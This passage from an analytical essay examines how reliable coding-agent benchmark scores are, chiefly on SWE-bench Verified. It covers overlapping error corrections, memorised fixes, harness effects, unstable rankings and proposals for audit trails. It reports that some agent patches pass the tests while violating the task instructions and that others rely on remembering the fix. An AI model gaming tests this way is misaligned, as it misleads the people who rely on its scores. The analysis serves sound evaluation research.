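The first three rows are different estimates of the same error, so subtracting more than one of them counts many wrong patches twice. They also use different definitions of "wrong". TestJack counts a patch as wrong only if the prompt gives a reason to, while SWE-Proof's auditor needs only a difference from the gold patch. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites another figure, 12.75%, from a manual review of 251 patches by an early GPT-4 agent.

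Corrections for different errors can also overlap. Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks, but 16 of those passes are wrong and 8 depend on memory. The number of sound passes is 64 if all the passes that depend on memory are also wrong, and 56 if none of them are.

Errors in a benchmark's tests can make a score too low or too high. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) repaired the tests for two tasks and regraded the same patches by Claude Opus 5.5. On one task, three patches that had failed now passed. On the other, the new tests covered behaviour that the instructions required, and one patch that had passed now failed. Both repairs made the grading more accurate, but their effects on the average score partly cancel.

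Sometimes two corrections conflict over the same pass. Correcting for memory would remove the pass GPT-5.2 got by using the parameter name `edit_only`, which it remembered. But if the tests were corrected for being too strict, they would accept other parameter names, and GPT-5.2 might well have passed without remembering anything.

The setup could matter more than any of these errors. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) scores GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2% in the harness mini-SWE-agent, almost 16 points above the 80.5%. Chance can't explain a gap that large between two runs of the same model on the same benchmark, so the limits, the effort setting, the environment or access to the fix must have differed. Scores in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also rose significantly when the organization upgraded its harness, environments and token limits in February 2026.

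Vals AI's results also rule out the possibility that all 82 tasks OpenAI found flawed are impossible, which would cap scores at 83.6%. Claude Opus 5, the leader on Vals AI's list, scored 97.0%, or 485 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Its score doesn't show how it passed them.

GPT-5.6 Sol passed the benchmark's tests 80.5% of the time in that harness. About six points of that score come from patches that violate the instructions, if the auditor read them correctly. More thorough tests would probably find more such patches. Some of the failed runs may have been correct, but nobody has checked them. We also don't know how much of the score comes from memory, because nobody has run the model on disguised versions of these tasks.

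### Do rankings survive when scores don't?

A benchmark that overstates every agent's score by ten points can still rank them correctly. When Chen and colleagues disguised the projects, DeepSeek-v4-Flash kept its lead of more than 25 points over the two OpenAI models, but GPT-5.4-mini went from 2.2 points ahead of GPT 5.1 to 0.6 points behind it.

Other corrections have much the same effect, preserving only large gaps. Under the stricter tests of Yu and colleagues, all 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified changed rank, with the first falling to fifth and the third to eighth. The original order of those agents meant very little, so these changes are less dramatic than they sound.

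*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026, when its entries dated from 2023 to 2025. The top two agents had each solved 396 tasks. All of the top ten had solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, so their scores differed only on the other 164. The paper also compared each of the top thirty agents with the next one down, using the task-by-task paired comparison described earlier. None of the 29 differences was larger than chance would explain, and the typical gap was one task. With gaps that small, almost any change to the tests will change the order of the list.

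Agents whose scores are further apart are easier to distinguish. Of all 435 pairs in the top thirty, 194 differed by more than chance would explain, and 41 still did after a correction for the number of comparisons. Liu and colleagues suggest two or three broad tiers instead of thirty ranks. Agents in the same tier aren't necessarily equal, because failing to detect a difference doesn't prove there is none. On the full SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks and a much wider spread of scores, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs were clearly different.

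Wang and colleagues audited 168 benchmarks and report that removing flawed tasks shifts model rankings. Their main figures, however, are average increases in score, and every model can gain ten points without the rankings changing. According to *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), the extra tests in UTBoost changed 11 rankings on SWE-bench Verified and 18 on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. This is a direct count of ranking changes, but without the size of each score gap, it doesn't show whether any real difference disappeared.

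Some choices can change the order even when the gaps are large:

- **Harness.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks in nine different harnesses, a range of 29.8 points. The whole top thirty spans only 8.8 points. Liu and colleagues also found that one harness did better than another with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and worse with GPT-4o, so no fixed adjustment for the harness can recover a ranking of the models.
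- **Scoring rule.** *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) looked at eight systems that appear on two benchmarks for making code faster. When the researchers scored the results from one benchmark by the other's rule, 11 of the 28 pairs came out in a different order from the other benchmark's official ranking. Part of that disagreement comes from the tasks, since the official rankings already disagreed on 9 pairs.
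- **Mix of projects.** *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) gave each of SWE-bench Verified's projects equal weight, so that Django no longer dominated. Some scores moved by as much as 12 points, and most pairs in the top ten were too close to order.

The top entry on a leaderboard also tends to be a lucky one, because luck helps decide which of several similarly able agents ranks first. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) used 200 random splits of the tasks and estimated that this effect inflates the leader's score on SWE-bench Verified by about two points, which is more than the lead reported in many announcements.

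### What should come with a score?

Zhu and colleagues proposed a checklist for benchmarks of AI agents in 2025. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the checklist covers the validity of the tasks and verdicts, and how results are reported. Experts apply it by hand, one benchmark at a time.

A checklist like this can stop authors from overlooking a known problem, but a benchmark can meet it and still support only a narrow claim. Ma and colleagues, for example, say their setup exceeds the checklist's standards, yet their experiment consists of one task.

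Ganhotra asks for more: no leaderboard without an "audit trail". Whoever publishes a score would also have to publish

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed,
- which unstated details the tests require,
- what the evaluators did to limit leaks,
- how uncertain the score is, and
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

He wants companies to do the same for their internal benchmarks. He also points out that OpenAI published the conclusions of its audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro but not its verdict on each task. Outsiders therefore can't exclude the broken tasks and recompute a score.

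A thorough review takes a lot of time. Engineers spent about 33 minutes per task on the one behind SWE-Bench Pro V2, but it was worth doing because it led Dan and colleagues to repair or retire 480 of the 731 tasks.

Automated audits cost far less. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes one that checked 50 complex biology tasks for under $15, or about 30 cents each. People still need to check the findings. Experts reviewed 56 major problems that Wang and colleagues' auditor had reported across 12 benchmarks, and fully confirmed 73% of them. They confirmed 92% of a sample of 25 from SWE-bench Verified, where the auditor could also read records of agents' attempts. A sensible compromise is to pay engineers to examine only the tasks that a program flags, although nobody will then look for the problems it missed.

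The cleaner tasks used for the second score may differ in difficulty from the rest, as they did for the Doubao-Seed agent, so the two scores need to be compared at equal difficulty. A company that picks the clean tasks after seeing its results can also pick the ones on which its model did well. Evaluators should therefore set the selection rule before they run the model.

Publishing the result for each task, with the exact model and harness, takes almost no effort. Readers could then compare two agents properly, weight the projects differently or drop a task that turns out to be broken. The public SWE-bench leaderboard publishes results for each task, but only 61 of its 134 entries for SWE-bench Verified name a single model in a usable form. Owners of private benchmarks could publish such results under anonymous task numbers without revealing the tasks.

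The list of unstated requirements is harder to publish safely. Buyers can use it to decide which failures to discount, but it also exposes what the hidden tests check to the next model. It is better to put those requirements in the instructions, as Dan and colleagues did, and then run every model again.
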